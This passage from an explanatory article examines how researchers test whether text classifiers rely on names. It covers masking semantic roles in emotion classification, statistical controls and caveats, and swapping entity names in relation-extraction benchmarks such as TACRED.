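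A newer proposal leaves the classifier as it is and corrects its output. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a brain-scan classifier that changed its answer from "tumour" to "healthy" when they masked irrelevant parts of the picture, with the tumour still visible. To measure such a bias towards one label, they compare how often the classifier chooses each label before and after random masking:

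bias = sum over labels of q × ln(q / p),

where p is a label's share of the predictions for complete inputs and q its share for masked ones. If an emotion classifier answers "anger" for 20 per cent of complete headlines but for 40 per cent of headlines with random words missing, the bias is 0.4 ln 2 + 0.6 ln 0.75, or about 0.10. Without a bias it would be zero.

Their correction is a small linear layer that takes the classifier's label scores, z, and returns Wz + b. They fit W and b so that the prediction for a masked input matches the classifier's prediction for the complete one. The correction reduced the bias on medical images, tables and exam questions, using the language model Llama 3.1 8B for the exam questions. In a test for name shortcuts, researchers should fit such a layer on texts with random words missing, not the names. If hiding a senator's name makes the classifier predict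 "anger" less often, that may be the effect they are looking for, and fitting the layer on texts with the names missing would train it to undo that effect.

### When the score rises

Oberländer and colleagues suggest that the experiencer might be a confounder because the classifier's score rises in the Without setting, where the experiencer is removed. This rule can miss shortcuts, though it seems reasonable to expect that removing a misleading clue would help. A shortcut lowers the score only if the test texts contradict it, which they seldom do after a random split.

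In the earlier example, a classifier that answered "anger" only for the senator's headlines was right for 82.0 per cent of the collection. A classifier retrained with her name hidden has no other clue, so it always answers "not anger" and is right for 80.0 per cent. The score falls by 2 points, as it would if the name were proper evidence. On the new headlines, where her name no longer predicted anger, the first classifier was right for only 77.6 per cent, so hiding the name raises the score by 2.4 points.

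In general, if the share of test texts with the name is w, and a proportion q of these are angry, the name changes accuracy by

w × q − w × (1 − q) = w(2q − 1).

This is positive whenever more than half of the senator's test headlines are angry, whether the name is a shortcut or evidence. Under the rule, a shortcut that holds throughout the collection will therefore always look like useful information.

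Masking names can also raise accuracy when no name has any connection with the label. Imagine 500 people who each appear in two training headlines and one test headline, with 20 per cent of headlines angry whoever appears in them. By chance, about 20 of these people will have two angry training headlines (500 × 0.2 × 0.2). A large classifier may memorise their names and label their 20 test headlines "anger", which is right for only about 4. Labelling them "not anger" would be right for about 16, so the classifier loses about 12 of the 500 test headlines, or 2.4 percentage points of accuracy. Masking the names removes this loss. The classifier has overfitted to accidents of the training texts that do not recur. The names and labels have no common cause here, so strictly speaking there is no confounder.

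Removing a misleading feature can lower a classifier's accuracy even if every label occurs equally often with every value of that feature. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, found this in linear models with more adjustable weights than training examples. Many settings of the weights fit the examples perfectly, and removing a feature changes which of them the training selects. The classifier may also become more dependent on other spurious features. Khani and Liang found similar effects in nonlinear models for toxic comments and photographs of faces.

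### Reading the result on two splits

A second comparison on an entity-disjoint split, where no test name occurs in training, removes some of this ambiguity. Researchers train As-Is and Without classifiers on both splits and measure the difference between their scores within each split. The entity-disjoint split may well make the task harder overall, but this affects both settings, so the differences are easier to compare across splits than the scores.

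| Without compared with As-Is, random split | Without compared with As-Is, entity-disjoint split | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | No change | The classifier memorised which labels went with particular entities |
| Falls | Falls | The role contains information that carries over to new entities |
| Falls | Rises | Memorised identities help with familiar entities and mislead with new ones |
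| Rises | Rises or no change | The role's words add harmful noise, for instance through overfitting |
| No change | No change | The classifier does not use the role, or other words contain the same information |

Suppose macro F1 falls from 0.60 to 0.55 on the random split when the experiencer is masked, but stays at 0.52 on the entity-disjoint split. The classifier probably gained those 5 points by recognising familiar people. If F1 also fell from 0.52 to 0.47 on the entity-disjoint split, recognising familiar people could not be the main reason. The classifier might instead use the difference between "I" and "officials", or the gender of a first name.

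Information that carries over to new entities is not always legitimate. A classifier that predicts anger more often for men will lose accuracy on both splits when their names are masked. Masking can also lower accuracy on both splits when a pretrained model has prior knowledge of a politician. Typed placeholders help narrow down the explanation because they keep the kind of entity but hide its identity and gender, and prevent the model from using prior knowledge about it.

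An unchanged score is the hardest result to interpret. Hooker and colleagues point out that either the removed input was of no use or another part of the input contains the same information. Madsen, Meade and colleagues use the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." Hiding "great" changes little, because "liked" also conveys the sentiment. They therefore hide more and more words until none are left, and rank the remaining words again after each removal, so that "liked" moves up once "great" is gone. On medical records of diabetes patients, which are repetitive, one common ranking method beat random removal only when they repeated the ranking.

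The equivalent for semantic roles is to mask them in combination. If hiding the experiencer or the target alone doesn't lower the score but hiding both lowers it by 6 points, the two contain overlapping information. In the Only setting, if a classifier that reads just the experiencer does clearly better than guessing, that role predicts the emotion, even if the rest of the text makes it unnecessary.

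### Controls

Masking any words removes some context, so a drop in macro F1 after masking the experiencer does not show that the experiencer matters more than other words. The standard control is to mask randomly chosen words in the same texts and compare the two drops. If macro F1 falls by 5 points when the experiencer is masked and by 4 points when a random span of the same length is masked, only 1 point is due to the role. This control needs several random draws, because each draw in the eight-word example has a one in eight chance of masking "hates".

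The shape of the hidden part matters as well as the amount. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023), classifiers trained on bird photographs with half of each picture missing were right for 71 per cent of pictures if the missing pixels were scattered, but for only 28 per cent if they formed a single rectangle. Text may behave differently, but the control should still use unbroken spans of the same length, so that a missing four-word stimulus is not compared with four missing words from different parts of the sentence. The spans should preferably come from similar positions too, because headlines often begin with the experiencer.

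Training the same classifier twice with different random seeds gives different scores, and these differences can be as large as the effect of masking. Hooker and colleagues trained five classifiers for each condition, and Oberländer and colleagues averaged over five or ten runs. Suppose the scores of individual runs have a standard deviation of 2 points. With five runs in each setting, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is √(2²/5 + 2²/5), or about 1.3 points. The 95 per cent confidence interval extends about 2.9 points either way, so a change of 2 points could easily be due to chance.

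Extra seeds do not enlarge the test set. Hase and colleagues account for chance in both the texts and the training runs by repeatedly resampling them and recalculating the difference. For names, it is better to resample whole entities, together with all their texts, because 40 headlines about one senator are not 40 independent pieces of evidence about names in general.

Finally, researchers need to know what a classifier would score if it had learned nothing. A classifier that always gives the same label finds every text with that label and none of the others. With K labels, its macro recall (the average of the recalls) is therefore 1/K. If the label's share of the test texts is s, its precision is s, and its macro F1 is

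(1/K) × 2s / (1 + s).

If a classifier gives every text the same one of six labels, and that label is correct for 27 per cent of the texts (s = 0.27), its macro recall is 17 per cent and its macro F1 is 7 per cent. Oberländer and colleagues report the same two values for RoBERTa on ECA, a collection with six emotions, in both the Without and the Only settings. The training had probably failed, and the classifier gave every text the same label. If so, we can't learn anything about the masked roles from the equal scores.

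## What masking showed in emotion classification

Oberländer and colleagues presented their masking study in December 2020 at a workshop on computational models of opinions, personality and emotions. According to the abstract, stimuli and targets carry information about the emotion in several collections of texts, while the experiencer "might be considered a confounder". Only the finding about experiencers concerns names, and it depends on one collection and the weaker of two classifiers.

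### Five collections and two classifiers

The study uses five English collections in which people had marked at least one role. Emotion-Stimulus contains sentences that FrameNet, a database of word meanings, associates with emotions. ElectoralTweets contains posts about the 2012 US presidential election, and GoodNewsEveryone contains headlines. The other two, Emotion Cause Analysis (ECA) and REMAN, are literary. *Who Feels What and Why?* (Kim and Klinger, 2018) introduced REMAN, which consists of three-sentence passages from Project Gutenberg, an online library of older books. The table gives the number of texts, their average length in tokens, and the number of annotations for each role.

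| Collection | Texts | Length | Stimulus | Cue | Target | Experiencer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion-Stimulus | 2,414 | 20.6 | 820 | none | none | none |
| ElectoralTweets | 4,056 | 19.1 | 2,427 | 2,930 | 2,824 | 29 |
| GoodNewsEveryone | 5,000 | 13.0 | 4,798 | 4,736 | 4,474 | 3,458 |
| REMAN | 1,720 | 72.0 | 609 | 1,720 | 706 | 1,050 |
| ECA | 2,558 | 62.2 | 2,485 | none | none | none |

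ElectoralTweets has so few marked experiencers because about 90 per cent of experiencers are the people who wrote the tweets, and the text has no words to mark for them. In REMAN, only the middle sentence of each passage has an emotion label, so the classifiers read only that sentence.

One classifier was a bi-LSTM (bidirectional long short-term memory network), which reads a text word by word in both directions, starting from a ready-made vector for each word that is the same in every sentence. The other was RoBERTa, which learned during pretraining to represent each word according to its context. Oberländer and colleagues thought the bi-LSTM might suit the altered texts better, and that RoBERTa's pretraining would help because the collections are small. They report averages over ten runs for the bi-LSTM and five for RoBERTa, on a random split of each collection.

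The paper does not specify whether the training texts, the test texts or both were masked, but its abstract describes training classifiers with the role fillers masked, which implies a new classifier for each setting. The scores fit this reading. On ECA, the bi-LSTM's macro F1 rises from 39 to 48 per cent when the stimulus is masked, and a network that had never seen the placeholder in training would be unlikely to improve that much.

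### The scores

Each cell below gives macro F1 in per cent, first for the bi-LSTM and then for RoBERTa. A dagger means that recall and F1 match those of a classifier that gives every text the same label.

| Collection | Role | As-Is | Without | Only | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECA | stimulus | 39 / 68 | 48 / 7† | 23 / 7† | 51 / 73 |
| Emotion-Stimulus | stimulus | 90 / 98 | 90 / 99 | 18 / 5† | 92 / 98 |
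| REMAN | cue | 25 / 66 | 8 / 5† | 8 / 5† | 19 / 78 |
| REMAN | stimulus | 25 / 66 | 19 / 47 | 4† / 4† | 12 / 43 |
| REMAN | experiencer | 25 / 66 | 19 / 56 | 6 / 4† | 21 / 56 |
| REMAN | target | 25 / 66 | 9 / 42 | 3 / 3† | 21 / 42 |
| ElectoralTweets | cue | 25 / 34 | 22 / 30 | 15 / 7† | 23 / 30 |
| ElectoralTweets | stimulus | 25 / 34 | 21 / 34 | 11 / 11 | 27 / 32 |
| ElectoralTweets | experiencer | 25 / 34 | 24 / 34 | 7† / 7† | 20 / 34 |
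| ElectoralTweets | target | 25 / 34 | 26 / 34 | 14 / 7† | 21 / 33 |
| GoodNewsEveryone | cue | 12 / 31 | 10 / 27 | 5† / 5† | 10 / 28 |
| GoodNewsEveryone | stimulus | 12 / 31 | 5† / 7 | 7 / 23 | 9 / 34 |
| GoodNewsEveryone | experiencer | 12 / 31 | 15 / 30 | 5† / 5† | 13 / 33 |
| GoodNewsEveryone | target | 12 / 31 | 8 / 5† | 5† / 5† | 11 / 32 |

Hiding the cue lowers both classifiers' scores in every collection that marks cues. The importance of the stimulus varies by collection, from a great deal to none at all. RoBERTa scores 99 per cent on Emotion-Stimulus with the stimuli hidden, so the rest of each sentence evidently indicates the emotion. In GoodNewsEveryone, it scores 23 per cent from the stimulus alone, compared with 31 per cent from the full headline. This is the best evidence in the study that a role contains the information a classifier needs. But the average stimulus there takes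 up more than half of the headline, and Oberländer and colleagues note that some stimuli cover all of it.

Differences in role length make the Without scores hard to compare as well. In the headlines, the average stimulus has 7.3 tokens, the target 4.9, the experiencer 2.0 and the cue 1.6, and hiding the two longest roles produces the largest drops. The study didn't hide random words as a control, but the cue and the experiencer are close enough in length for a rough comparison. Hiding the cue lowers RoBERTa's score by 4 points and hiding the experiencer lowers it by 1, even though the cue is slightly shorter. This suggests that RoBERTa relies more on the words that express the emotion than on who feels it.

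### One label for every text

Twelve of RoBERTa's 14 Only scores and three of its Without scores look as if the classifier gave every text the same label. When the classifiers read only the experiencer in GoodNewsEveryone, RoBERTa has 3 per cent precision, 10 per cent recall and an F1 of 5 per cent, and the bi-LSTM has 93, 10 and 5.

All six numbers follow from a single assumption. Suppose there are ten labels, and the classifier always chooses the same one, which is correct for 30 per cent of the texts. The formula for a constant answer gives a macro recall of 10 per cent and a macro F1 of about 5 per cent. Macro precision depends on a convention, because precision is zero divided by zero for each of the nine labels the classifier never uses. If the software counts those nine as 0, the average is 0.3/10, or 3 per cent. If it counts them as 1, the average is 9.3/10, or 93 per cent.

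This is an inference from the published tables, which do not include the predictions. The number of labels is also uncertain. The paper describes merging the headline labels into the psychologist Robert Plutchik's eight primary emotions, but a recall of 10 per cent suggests ten labels. It lists seven labels for ECA, but RoBERTa's recall of 17 per cent fits six.

If the inference is right, these cells do not measure what a role contains. RoBERTa scores the same 5 per cent on the cues in GoodNewsEveryone as on the experiencers, although a cue such as "infuriated" strongly suggests anger. It probably learned only to predict the most common label. The ECA result without the stimulus is even harder to explain any other way. About 85 per cent of each text was still visible, and the bi-LSTM scored 48 per cent, but RoBERTa scored 7 per cent, even though it is much the better classifier on full texts.

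The experiencer's Only scores should be the best evidence on name shortcuts. RoBERTa's result has a dagger in all three collections that mark experiencers, and the bi-LSTM's has one in two of them. In REMAN, the bi-LSTM's recall is 11 per cent, which is also no better than always giving the same answer when there are nine labels. These results cannot show whether names predict emotions.

### Is the experiencer a confounder?

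The claim therefore depends on the Without setting. In GoodNewsEveryone, hiding the experiencers raises the bi-LSTM's F1 from 12 to 15 per cent, which by the study's rule makes the experiencer a confounder, while RoBERTa's F1 falls from 31 to 30. In REMAN, F1 falls from 25 to 19 for the bi-LSTM and from 66 to 56 for RoBERTa. ElectoralTweets has only 29 experiencers, and a test set of about 400 tweets would contain around three of them, too few to matter either way.

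The bi-LSTM's result on the headlines is also weak evidence, because its recall with the full text is 14 per cent and a constant answer would get 10. Oberländer and colleagues recommend taking the result "with a grain of salt" because RoBERTa's results do not confirm it. They suggest that RoBERTa may use context to make up for missing words, or that its higher score may leave less room for improvement. Their abstract omits this caution and the fact that the rise occurred in only one collection.

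The same rule would also make the stimulus a confounder in ECA, where hiding it raises the bi-LSTM's F1 by 9 points, three times as much as hiding the experiencers does in the headlines. That conclusion is strange, because the stimulus is about as legitimate as any evidence a classifier could use.

The Position setting, where the bi-LSTM scores 51 per cent on ECA, offers a better explanation. Placeholders also show where the stimulus is, which may help in a text of 62 tokens. Hiding the words lowers the score by 3 points compared with the marked text.

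We can make the same comparison for the experiencer. In GoodNewsEveryone, the bi-LSTM scores 13 per cent with the experiencer marked and 15 with it hidden, so 2 points of its 3-point gain remain. RoBERTa falls from 33 to 30. In REMAN, the bi-LSTM loses 2 points, but RoBERTa scores 56 per cent whether the experiencer is marked or hidden, so the loss of the names can't explain its drop from 66 to 56.

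Two things suggest that RoBERTa's 66 per cent for the full REMAN texts is not a sound baseline. First, it is too high for the precision and recall printed with it, which are 67 and 60. F1 for any single label is at most the average of precision and recall, so macro F1 is at most the average of macro precision and macro recall. Here that limit is 64 per cent, even allowing for rounding, so at least one of the three numbers must be wrong. Second, the collapsed classifiers have a recall of 12 per cent in the cue experiments, as expected with eight labels, and 11 per cent in those on the other three roles, as expected with nine. If the cue experiments did use fewer labels, and the one As-Is score belongs to them, it is not comparable with the results for the other roles. This would also help explain why marking the target seems to lower RoBERTa's score by 24 points.

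Even if the rise from 12 to 15 per cent is real, it does not show that particular people are associated with particular emotions in the headlines. Chance patterns memorised from the training texts can produce the same rise, as in the example of 500 people with three headlines each. Oberländer and colleagues did not count how often each name appeared with each emotion or try an entity-disjoint split, which would help to tell these explanations apart. They also did not separate named experiencers from others such as "officials", so the share of experiencers that could act as a name shortcut is unknown.

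### How much could be chance

The tables give averages but not how much the runs varied. If single runs have a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two averages of ten runs has a standard error of about 0.45σ. With σ = 2 points, a difference of 3 points is about 3.4 standard errors, which would be hard to attribute to chance. With σ = 5, it is only 1.3 standard errors, and chance could easily explain it. The averages are also rounded, so the true difference between 12 and 15 could be anything from 2 to 4 points.

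ElectoralTweets gives some idea of whether σ is closer to 2 or 5. If the Position setting does nothing to tweets without an experiencer span, it changes at most 29 of 4,056 tweets. Yet the bi-LSTM's F1 falls from 25 to 20 per cent. That drop is 5.6 standard errors if σ = 2, but 2.2 if σ = 5. So either the runs vary a lot, or the setting affected the other tweets in some way that the paper doesn't describe. In either case, it would be unwise to conclude much from a change of 3 points. RoBERTa's score stays at 34 per cent, as expected when so few tweets change.

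Ten runs do not remove the effect of which headlines happened to land in the test set either, if they all use the same 500. Macro scores are particularly sensitive to rare emotions. In Bostan and colleagues' count of the original labels, trust makes up less than 2 per cent, which would be about nine test headlines. With ten labels, getting four more of these nine right would raise macro recall by about 4 points, as much as the bi-LSTM's whole rise from 14 to 18 per cent. The actual number of headlines depends on how the labels were merged, but a rise of that size may come from only a few.

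The experiencer result is also one of 14 comparisons between As-Is and Without for each classifier. The bi-LSTM's score rises in three of them: for the stimulus in ECA, the experiencer in GoodNewsEveryone and the target in ElectoralTweets. Oberländer and colleagues call the target a confounder as well, but the score rises by only 1 point there, which chance could easily produce even if σ is 3.

### What later work adds

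Three years later, Klinger, who co-wrote the masking study, summarised it much less cautiously. He writes that knowing the roles does affect emotion classification, either because it makes the relevant part of the text more explicit, as with the stimulus, or "because of biases (emoter)", where "emoter" means the experiencer. The Position results on ECA, where both classifiers improved, give some support to the explanation for the stimulus. But he doesn't mention that only one classifier showed the experiencer effect, and in only one collection, so someone who reads only his summary would take the bias to be an established result.

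No one seems to have published a repeat of the role-masking experiment with newer models. Klinger notes that little work has used roles to classify the emotion of a sentence, but several studies are relevant to parts of the question.

Names seem to cause some errors. *Detecting Perceived Emotions in Hurricane Disasters* (2020) examines 200 mistakes that BERT made on tweets about hurricanes, 25 for each of eight emotions, and attributes 15 per cent of them to mentions of entities. In one case, BERT found aggressiveness in a tweet reporting that Mexico had offered aid to Texas. The researchers judged the cause by reading the errors. To confirm it, one would have to replace "Mexico" with another country and see whether BERT's answer changed.

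*Simpler becomes Harder* (2024) did hide names, but it was testing whether classifiers' predictions stay the same when a sentence is simplified, as they should. An automatic tool found the named entities, and the researchers replaced each with the placeholder "NAME". In English news texts, predictions of emotion and of whether news was fake then changed less often between the original and simplified versions, while topic predictions changed more often. So names, or differences in how the two versions used them, had influenced the emotion classifiers. This doesn't show that the emotion predictions became more accurate, because a placeholder that pushed every sentence towards the same emotion would also make them more consistent.

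In emotion classification, the closest method to an entity-disjoint split is testing a classifier on topics left out of its training data. In *Topic Bias in Emotion Classification*, Wegge and Klinger (2023) ran a topic model, which groups texts with similar content, on six collections. Many topics were associated with particular emotions, such as death with sadness and alcohol with disgust in ISEAR. Some topics were close to being names. Two in a collection of tweets were "clinton" and "trump", and one in a collection of children's stories consisted of Beatrix Potter's characters.

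They then trained classifiers with one topic left out, and tested them on that topic and on the topics used in training. On ISEAR, the average score was 68 for the training topics and 59 for the held-out ones. The gap was 4 or 5 points in two other collections of personal reports, and 1 point in the tweets and the stories. The gap for tweets is an average over eleven topics, so it does not rule out a larger effect for the two politicians.

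Wegge and Klinger also tried to remove the bias. Their first method, deleting the most typical words of each topic, resembles masking names, and it did not help. On one collection, the score for held-out topics fell from 69 to 54, and the gap between familiar and held-out topics grew from 5 points to 15. Their other method, gradient reversal, adds a part to the network that predicts the topic and trains the rest to make that prediction harder. It raised the score for held-out topics from 59 to 65 on ISEAR but cut it from 46 to 23 on the tweets. The abstract's claim that gradient reversal reduces the problem is therefore true for only some collections. On average over the five collections with emotion labels, the score for held-out topics fell from 62 to 58.

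*Language Models (Mostly) Do Not Consider Emotion Triggers When Predicting Emotion* (Singh, Caragea and Li, 2023) provides similar evidence. Three linguistics students marked the words that triggered the emotion in 900 social media posts. Singh and colleagues trained a classifier, EmoBERTa, and used SHAP, which assigns each word a share of the prediction, to find the words that mattered most to it. These words overlapped little with the marked triggers, with an F1 of about 0.2. They matched the key phrases of the posts much better, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.96. Singh and colleagues conclude that such models pick up the topics of a collection more than the causes of emotions. However, EmoBERTa was not good at classifying emotions, with a macro F1 between 0.34 and 0.48, and a better classifier might rely on different words.

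GPT-4 did better, with an F1 between 0.65 and 0.68 for the triggers, but the researchers had asked it to list the words that were most important for its answer. A language model can list the right words without having relied on them, so this score doesn't show whether GPT-4 used the triggers. Hiding them and checking whether the answer changes would be a better test.

Recent work on emotions in conversations mostly asks language models to find causes directly. *Generation or Judgement?* (2026) prompts models for the emotion of each utterance and the utterances that caused it. *CLUE* (2026) tests a model on 825 emotional utterances whose causes people had marked, and a second language model judges whether the first model's reasoning uses one of these causes to explain the emotion. CLUE's method improves both this measure and the emotion score. In both papers, though, the evidence comes from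 what the model wrote, not from what happens when a cause is missing.

*They Are Not the Same* (2026) makes a distinction that would be useful in a new masking study. Its instructions separate earlier conversation turns that directly cause an emotion from those that only help to interpret it. A turn belongs to the second group only if removing it would weaken the interpretation. Masking could lower a classifier's score by removing either kind of information. In a headline about a senator who is furious over a vote, her name does not cause the anger, but it may help a reader understand why the vote matters to her.

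## Separating a name from its type: relation extraction

When Oberländer and colleagues replaced an experiencer with an X, they hid both who the person was and that it was a person. Studies of relation extraction have separated the two. In this task, a classifier reads a sentence with two marked entities and names the relation the sentence expresses between them. For "SpaceX was founded by Elon Musk", the answer is "founded by". The types of the entities rule out many answers, such as "daughter of" for a company and a person. But the classifier should use the words around the names to decide whether Musk founded SpaceX or only visited it.

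### Five versions of the same sentence

*Learning from Context or Names?* (Peng, Gao and colleagues, 2020) compares three classifiers on TACRED, a collection of 106,264 English examples that gives the type of each entity. One of TACRED's 42 labels, "no relation", applies to 79.5 per cent of the examples. The first classifier is a CNN (convolutional neural network), which looks for short patterns of neighbouring words. The other two are BERT and MTB, a version of BERT with extra pretraining on sentences that mention the same pair of entities. The table gives each classifier's micro F1, in per cent, for five kinds of input.

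| Input | Example | CNN | BERT | MTB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context and names | SpaceX was founded by Elon Musk | 54.7 | 68.3 | 69.1 |
| Context and types | [organisation] was founded by [person] | 59.1 | 68.6 | 69.6 |
| Context only | [subject] was founded by [object] | 44.1 | 57.0 | 58.1 |
| Names only | SpaceX, Elon Musk | 43.4 | 46.6 | 43.3 |
| Types only | [organisation], [person] | 29.5 | 27.7 | 30.4 |

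Micro F1 pools all the relations before calculating a single score, whereas macro F1 gives each label equal weight. "No relation" does not count as a relation here, so

micro F1 = 2 × correct / (predicted + actual),

where "predicted" is the number of sentences for which the classifier names a relation, "actual" is the number that have one, and "correct" is the number for which it names the right one. Suppose 200 of 1,000 sentences express a relation. A classifier that names a relation for 180 sentences, and the right one for 130, has a micro F1 of 260/380, or 68 per cent. A program that always answers "no relation" is right for 800 sentences, but its micro F1 is zero.

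BERT's score falls by 11.3 points with plain placeholders but does not fall with typed placeholders, which hide identity just as well. The drop therefore comes mainly from losing the type of each name, rather than the identities of particular people and companies.

BERT still scores 19 points higher from names alone than from types alone, so names contain information beyond the type. This information adds nothing to the overall score once BERT can read the context and the types. It may overlap with the context, or it may help on some sentences and hurt on others. Peng and colleagues report that BERT with types repeats 95.7 per cent of the correct answers it gives with names, but only 68.1 per cent of the wrong ones. Names therefore seem to affect which mistakes BERT makes, though some of the difference may be chance variation between training runs.

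The CNN scores 4.4 points higher when the names are masked. Peng and colleagues suggest that the model uses context poorly and overfits to the names.

### What went wrong without the names

To find out why BERT did worse with context only, Peng and colleagues looked at errors that it made with this input but not with the full sentence. They took a 10 per cent sample, dropped the sentences with wrong labels and sorted the rest by hand.

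In 42 per cent of these errors, the sentence still had a clear pattern that BERT missed. For example, BERT found no relation between the two hidden entities in a sentence that describes Jacinto Suarez as a deputy to the Central American Parliament. In another 31 per cent, masking left no pattern. "The leader of the Baptist group, Laura Silsby" indicates her religion only if "Baptist" is visible. In the remaining 27 per cent, masking made the sentence ambiguous. If someone moves to "Camp Hope, Iraq" and "Iraq" is hidden, the place could be a country or a state, which are separate labels in TACRED.

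Only the 42 per cent point to a shortcut. The name is proper evidence in the "Baptist" sentence, and the "Iraq" sentence is missing the type. Peng and colleagues think BERT may have relied on names in the 42 per cent because it did not understand the wording. But the plain placeholders also hid the types, and BERT may have needed to know that one entity was a person and the other an organisation. Running the same sentences with typed placeholders would show which explanation is right.

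Both names and typed placeholders can cause errors in BERT's output. With names, BERT labelled a woman who "was born in Washington state" as living there. In the training data, "Washington" occurs only with the label for state of residence. With typed placeholders, BERT failed on a sentence about a boy whom the Dutch foreign ministry identified as Ruben and the media as Ruben van Assouw. Replacing both names with [person] removed the shared first name, and BERT no longer identified them as two names for the same boy.

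### Less training data and other collections

BERT seems to learn names faster than wording. With 1 per cent of the TACRED training data, or about 680 examples, it scored 22.0 per cent from names alone and 21.1 per cent from full sentences. But with 10 per cent of the data, it scored 43.3 per cent from names alone and 57.9 per cent from full sentences.

Peng and colleagues therefore pretrained BERT further, teaching it to match Wikipedia sentences whose entities have the same relation in Wikidata. They hid each name with 70 per cent probability so that BERT could not just memorise the pairs. The extra pretraining raised the full-sentence score from 21.1 to 48.5 per cent with 1 per cent of the training data, but only from 68.3 to 69.5 per cent with all of it.

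Plain masking hurts performance more on some datasets than on others. BERT lost 10 points of accuracy on Wiki80, which covers 80 relations from Wikidata, but only 1.5 points of micro F1 on ChemProt, whose relations link chemicals to proteins. This fits the TACRED results, because a plain placeholder hides little about the type when every example has a chemical and a protein.

### Swapping names instead of hiding them

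The scores with typed placeholders show that a classifier does not need names, but they don't show whether one trained with names relies on them. To test an existing classifier, researchers can replace each name with another of the same type and see whether the classifier's answer changes. This avoids adding placeholders that were absent from its training data. Unlike masking, a swap can also introduce a name that the classifier associates with the wrong answer.

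*A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) defines entity bias as systematic changes in a model's predictions when only the entity changes and the rest of the sentence contains enough evidence for the correct label.

Wang, Hooi and colleagues (2023), in *How Fragile is Relation Extraction under Entity Replacements?*, swapped the entity names in TACRED's test set. They first removed sentences with wrong entity annotations, such as "Bank of America" marked as a person, which made up more than 10 per cent of the set. They then replaced people with people and organisations with organisations, drawing at random from 902,007 personal names and 24,933 organisations in Wikipedia. F1 fell from 72.7 to 45.0 per cent for LUKE, a pretrained model that represents entities as well as words, and from 74.6 to 49.3 per cent for IRE, which also takes each entity's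 type as input.

One sentence originally described Assaf Ramon as the son of the astronaut Ilan Ramon, and LUKE correctly identified the relation. When the son's name was replaced with Aaron Morgan and the father's with Ángel Guillermo Heredia Hernández, LUKE predicted "no relation", even though the words "the son of" were still there. It may have relied on the shared surname, which is a reasonable clue but should not have been necessary.

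These scores are close to a worst case because the procedure keeps swapping the names in each sentence until the classifier gets it wrong, up to 200 times. If a random name misleads the classifier on a particular sentence only 1 per cent of the time, the chance that the answer stays right through 200 swaps is 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13 per cent. The test therefore measures whether some name can mislead the classifier more than it measures how often a new name does.

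Two later studies also tested LUKE with swapped names. *Rethinking Relation Extraction* (He, Chu and colleagues, 2025) chose the new names using a network that predicts the relation from the names alone. To avoid unnatural combinations, it kept the one of several candidate sentences to which the language model GPT-2 assigned the highest probability. *A Variational Approach for Mitigating Entity Bias in Relation Extraction* (Mensah, Kochkina and colleagues, 2025) used Wikipedia names that were not in the training set.

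| Study | How it chose the new names | Ordinary TACRED | Names swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | At random, with up to 200 repeats | 72.7 | 45.0 |
| He and colleagues | For low bias and natural wording | 70.8 | 44.4 |
| Mensah and colleagues | From Wikipedia, without overlap | 71.1 | 63.8 |

The loss is about 27 points in the first two studies but only 7 in the third. Mensah and colleagues say they followed the 2023 procedure, but such a small drop suggests that they did not repeat the swaps until the classifier failed. The low-bias names may have been harder because a name with a weak link to the correct relation can have a strong link to a wrong one. The 7-point loss is probably the better guide to how a classifier will do on next year's news, since nobody will choose the names in that news to defeat it.

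Mensah and colleagues also trained LUKE with typed placeholders. It scored 63.6 per cent on ordinary data, almost the same as with swapped names. The large version of RoBERTa scored 62.0 with placeholders and 61.5 with swapped names. By both methods, familiar names seem to contribute 7 to 9 points, whereas BERT lost nothing with typed placeholders in 2020. Larger models may benefit more from names, but the placeholders may also have worked differently in the two studies. Otherwise, it is hard to explain why BERT scored over 6 points more with them than the much larger RoBERTa.

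Training on swapped names can recover much of the lost score. For each training sentence, He and colleagues made a copy with other names of the same type and penalised the classifier for giving the two versions different probabilities. Together with a smaller change to the loss function, this raised LUKE's score on their swapped test from 44.4 to 62.4 per cent and lowered its ordinary score by less than 1 point. Without the swapped copies, LUKE scored only 45.8 per cent on the swapped test. Both the training copies and the test replace names with others of the same type, so the gain may be smaller when the text changes in other ways.

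### When a swap changes the right answer

Swapping names is a fair test only if the correct answer stays the same. Matching names by a broad type such as "organisation" does not always ensure this, because a football club could then replace a singer's record label. In *On the Robustness of Document-Level Relation Extraction Models to Entity Name Variations*, Meng, Hu and colleagues (2024) therefore looked up a narrower type for each entity in Wikidata and replaced record labels with other record labels. If a document used two names for one entity, such as "Sony Music" and "Sony", the replacement also had two names.

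The text must also state the relation. Arzt, Hanbury and colleagues (2025) point out in *Relation Extraction or Pattern Matching?* that some labels in NYT, a collection of *New York Times* sentences, come from a database rather than the text. One sentence is labeled with a man's nationality but never mentions it. If researchers swap his name and keep the label, they will count a classifier as wrong for changing its answer, even though the name was the only evidence for the old one.

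Replacing names also changes how well known the entities are. In Meng and colleagues' test documents, the median number of Wikidata relations involving an entity fell from 81 to 13, and the share of mentions that also occurred in the training documents fell from 27 to 7 per cent. A classifier could therefore score lower because it can no longer use a shortcut learned in training or because it can no longer use knowledge from pretraining. The classifiers mostly failed by missing relations. One classifier's recall fell from 65.5 to 37.3 per cent, while its precision fell only from 84.6 to 81.5 per cent.

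### Limiting what a classifier reads from a name

Typed placeholders remove names completely, which also removes useful clues such as Ruben's first name. The variational method of Mensah and colleagues makes names less precise instead. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, x. For each token of an entity, two small networks calculate a mean μ and a standard deviation σ from x, and the method draws a random version

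z = μ + εσ,

where ε is noise from a standard normal distribution. The classifier then reads

x′ = (1 − β)x + βz,

with β = 0.5 in the reported results. The other words stay as they are.

Training adds a penalty for the distance between the distribution of z and a standard normal distribution. For each number in the list, this penalty is

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

The penalty is zero if μ = 0 and σ = 1, when z is noise that contains nothing about the name. With μ = 2 and σ = 0.5, it is about 2.3. Keeping information about a name in z therefore increases the penalty, so the network should keep only what helps it to predict the relation. But with β = 0.5, half of the original x always remains, so the classifier can still recognise many names.

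The table gives micro F1 on ordinary data and after the swap. REFinD is a financial dataset and BioRED is a biomedical one. The causal method, an earlier alternative, replaces the vector that represents an entity with a central point among the vectors of similar entities.

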